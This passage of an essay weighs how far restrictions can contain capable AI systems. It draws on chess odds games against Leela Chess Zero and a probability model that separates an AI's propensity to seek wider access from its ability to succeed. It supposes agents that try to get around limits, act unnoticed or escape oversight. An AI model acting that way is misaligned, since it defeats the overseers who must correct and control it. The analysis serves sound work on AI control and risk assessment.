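Their analysis helps an assessor find channels, but it doesn't show whether $q$ is rising. They describe a gap between what AI systems can do and what people can control, but note that the two have no common scale. Protection might be adequate even if the gap widens, or already inadequate if it stays constant. To estimate $q$, researchers would need a reliable record of failures. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* warns that limits in Europe's reporting rules could let incidents like the one at Hugging Face go unreported.

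### Skill against a handicap in chess

Chess offers a much better record of what happens when a highly skilled player has fewer means of acting. In a game at odds, the stronger side starts without some of its pieces. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source neural-network chess program, and its developers have adapted versions of it to play people at odds.

The table below gives results from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). Each player had three minutes plus one or two seconds per move in blitz, and 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move in classical games. On the international rating scale, an International Master is usually around 2400, and the very best players are above 2700.

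| Leela starts without | Time limit | Opponents | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | Classical | An International Master and a player rated 2081 | 2 wins |
| A rook | Classical | Players with an average rating of 2166 | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| A rook | Mostly blitz | Grandmasters from the world's top 50, average 2714 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| Two knights | Classical | Mostly players aged 12 or 13 | 1 win, 3 draws, 1 loss |
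| A queen (opponent lacks a knight) | Blitz | Felix Xie, International Master | Won 32–25 |
| A queen (opponent lacks a knight) | Blitz | Jeffery Xiong, grandmaster above 2700 in blitz | Lost 20–14 |

Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, lost to Leela 14–2 when it gave up a knight and 9.5–4.5 when it gave up a rook. He drew a match at even faster "bullet" chess when Leela gave up its queen. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura had expected the change from a knight to a rook to make more difference.

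An extra rook is a huge advantage, but people had to play almost perfectly to keep it. In the classical games at rook odds, nobody won with an accuracy below 97 percent, as measured by another chess engine, and some players lost with 90 to 92 percent. Leela kept the position complicated until its opponent overlooked something. The people who won managed to simplify the game.

Extra time to think helped people playing against Leela more than a somewhat larger handicap did. At rook odds, Leela performed like a player rated 2909 in blitz but only 2321 in classical games. It moved quickly in both, so the difference of nearly 600 points comes mostly from the extra time its human opponents had. Leela Chess Zero estimates that increasing the handicap from a knight to a rook lowers the rating a person needs for an even classical game by only about 200 points, from about 2600 to about 2400. If the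 same is true of AI oversight, slowing an agent down may sometimes protect people more than taking away another tool.

The same handicap has also become less effective over time. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that an older engine, Komodo Dragon, won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10 in three matches against grandmasters at knight odds. Leela, which had been trained to play at a disadvantage, then won 14, drew 2 and lost 2 against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. Komodo Dragon was already much stronger than any person at ordinary chess, so general strength was not enough to overcome the handicap. By analogy, an AI system that has practiced working under restrictions may get around them more often than an equally capable one that hasn't.

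Very large handicaps can still let a weak player win. In the discussion of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, someone who had played only about 15 ordinary games of chess describes beating Leela within about ten tries when Leela started without its bishops and knights. Once Leela had only a couple of pieces left, the player could check each of its possible moves for danger. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which skill loses most of its value only when very few actions are left.

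The many casual online games against Leela probably exaggerate its strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people stop playing once they win consistently, and that they move too fast because Leela does. The Jerusalem event avoided much of this by offering prize money, but it had only 38 games.

### Why chess is a poor guide to the open world

In some ways, chess makes restrictions look more reliable than they are. Both players see the whole board and know every legal move. Leela can regain a queen by moving a pawn to the far side of the board, but it can't invent a new piece, get help from a spectator or change the score. An agent on a real network may find an action that nobody listed, and it may act without anyone noticing.

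In other ways, chess makes restrictions look weaker. The human player has to play alone, without a computer, and has to keep making moves. People who oversee an AI system can work in teams, use other AI systems, take a week to decide or shut the system down. They can also change the rules when they discover a problem. Leela could practice over huge numbers of games in which losing had almost no consequences, while an agent caught trying to escape may not get a second attempt.

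Many real tasks also leave less room for skill than chess, where a better player can nearly always find a better move. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in areas such as political forecasting, chance causes much of the error, and people are already close to the limit of what anyone can achieve. If they are right, being much more intelligent would sometimes help a system very little. But finding a security flaw in a computer network is closer to chess than political forecasting is, so greater skill could help a system more there.

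*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* itself draws only a limited lesson from the games. Its author doubts that developers can safely confine AI systems and have them solve alignment. The author expects people to struggle to tell good research from research that only looks good, and expects developers to respond when a system fails at the task by making it more intelligent and giving it more tools. The author's doubt is not based on any superhuman ability to escape.

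### What the system tries to do

A chess engine always tries to win, but an AI system may not try to gain more access even if it could. Let $g$ be the chance that people widen the system's access on their own initiative. If they don't, let $t$ be the chance that the system tries to gain wider access and $s$ the chance that it succeeds if it tries. Then

$$q=g+(1-g)\,t\,s.$$

Ability mostly affects $s$, and propensity mostly affects $t$. Suppose that $g$ is zero and that two systems would each succeed 60 percent of the time if they tried. If one tries half the time and the other tries once in 60 times, their values of $q$ are 0.3 and 0.01, the same two values as at the start of the section. Two equally capable systems under identical restrictions can therefore pose very different risks.

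So $q$ need not rise as systems become more capable, and it would fall if developers reduced $t$ faster than $s$ increased. The better behavior of Anthropic's newer models may be a step in that direction, if it holds outside simulations. LawZero is trying to bring $t$ close to zero with its Scientist AI.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) also treats the effectiveness of restrictions as dependent on a model's propensities. It therefore leaves aside whether strict guardrails could stop near-future models, and examines whether those models will have dangerous capabilities. It also argues that alignment with a developer's intentions is sufficient for control but not necessary, since strong enough safety measures might control an unaligned system. The malfunctions that Stix and colleagues describe give reason to doubt that alignment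 is sufficient in practice, because a system with good goals can still break down.

Alignment also lowers $b$, because an aligned system is less likely to misuse wide access. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) therefore calls alignment a failsafe in case people lose control. It ranks an aligned superintelligence that nobody controls above a misaligned one that people do control. In the model, the order depends on how well the control works. If alignment reduces $b$ from 0.2 to 0.02, an aligned system with no restrictions has a risk of 0.02. A misaligned but restricted system has a higher risk, 0.061, if $q$ is 0.3, but a lower one, 0.003, if $q$ is 0.01. A system that is both aligned and restricted, with a $q$ of 0.01, has the lowest risk, about 0.001.

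Minai doubts that anyone can align a generally intelligent agent completely. To be useful in unfamiliar situations, such an agent needs autonomy, imagination and the ability to revise its plans, and these would also help it deceive or disobey. If it keeps learning, it may also lose the good behavior it started with. Minai thinks the best possible result is behavior that almost everyone finds acceptable almost all the time, as we expect of well-behaved people. We also restrict what such people can do. For example, a trusted accountant may still need a second signature on a large payment.

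Good behavior can also raise $g$, since a company may relax the limits on an agent that has proved reliable. If there is a 30 percent chance that the company does this, $q$ is at least 0.3, even if the agent never tries to get around a limit.
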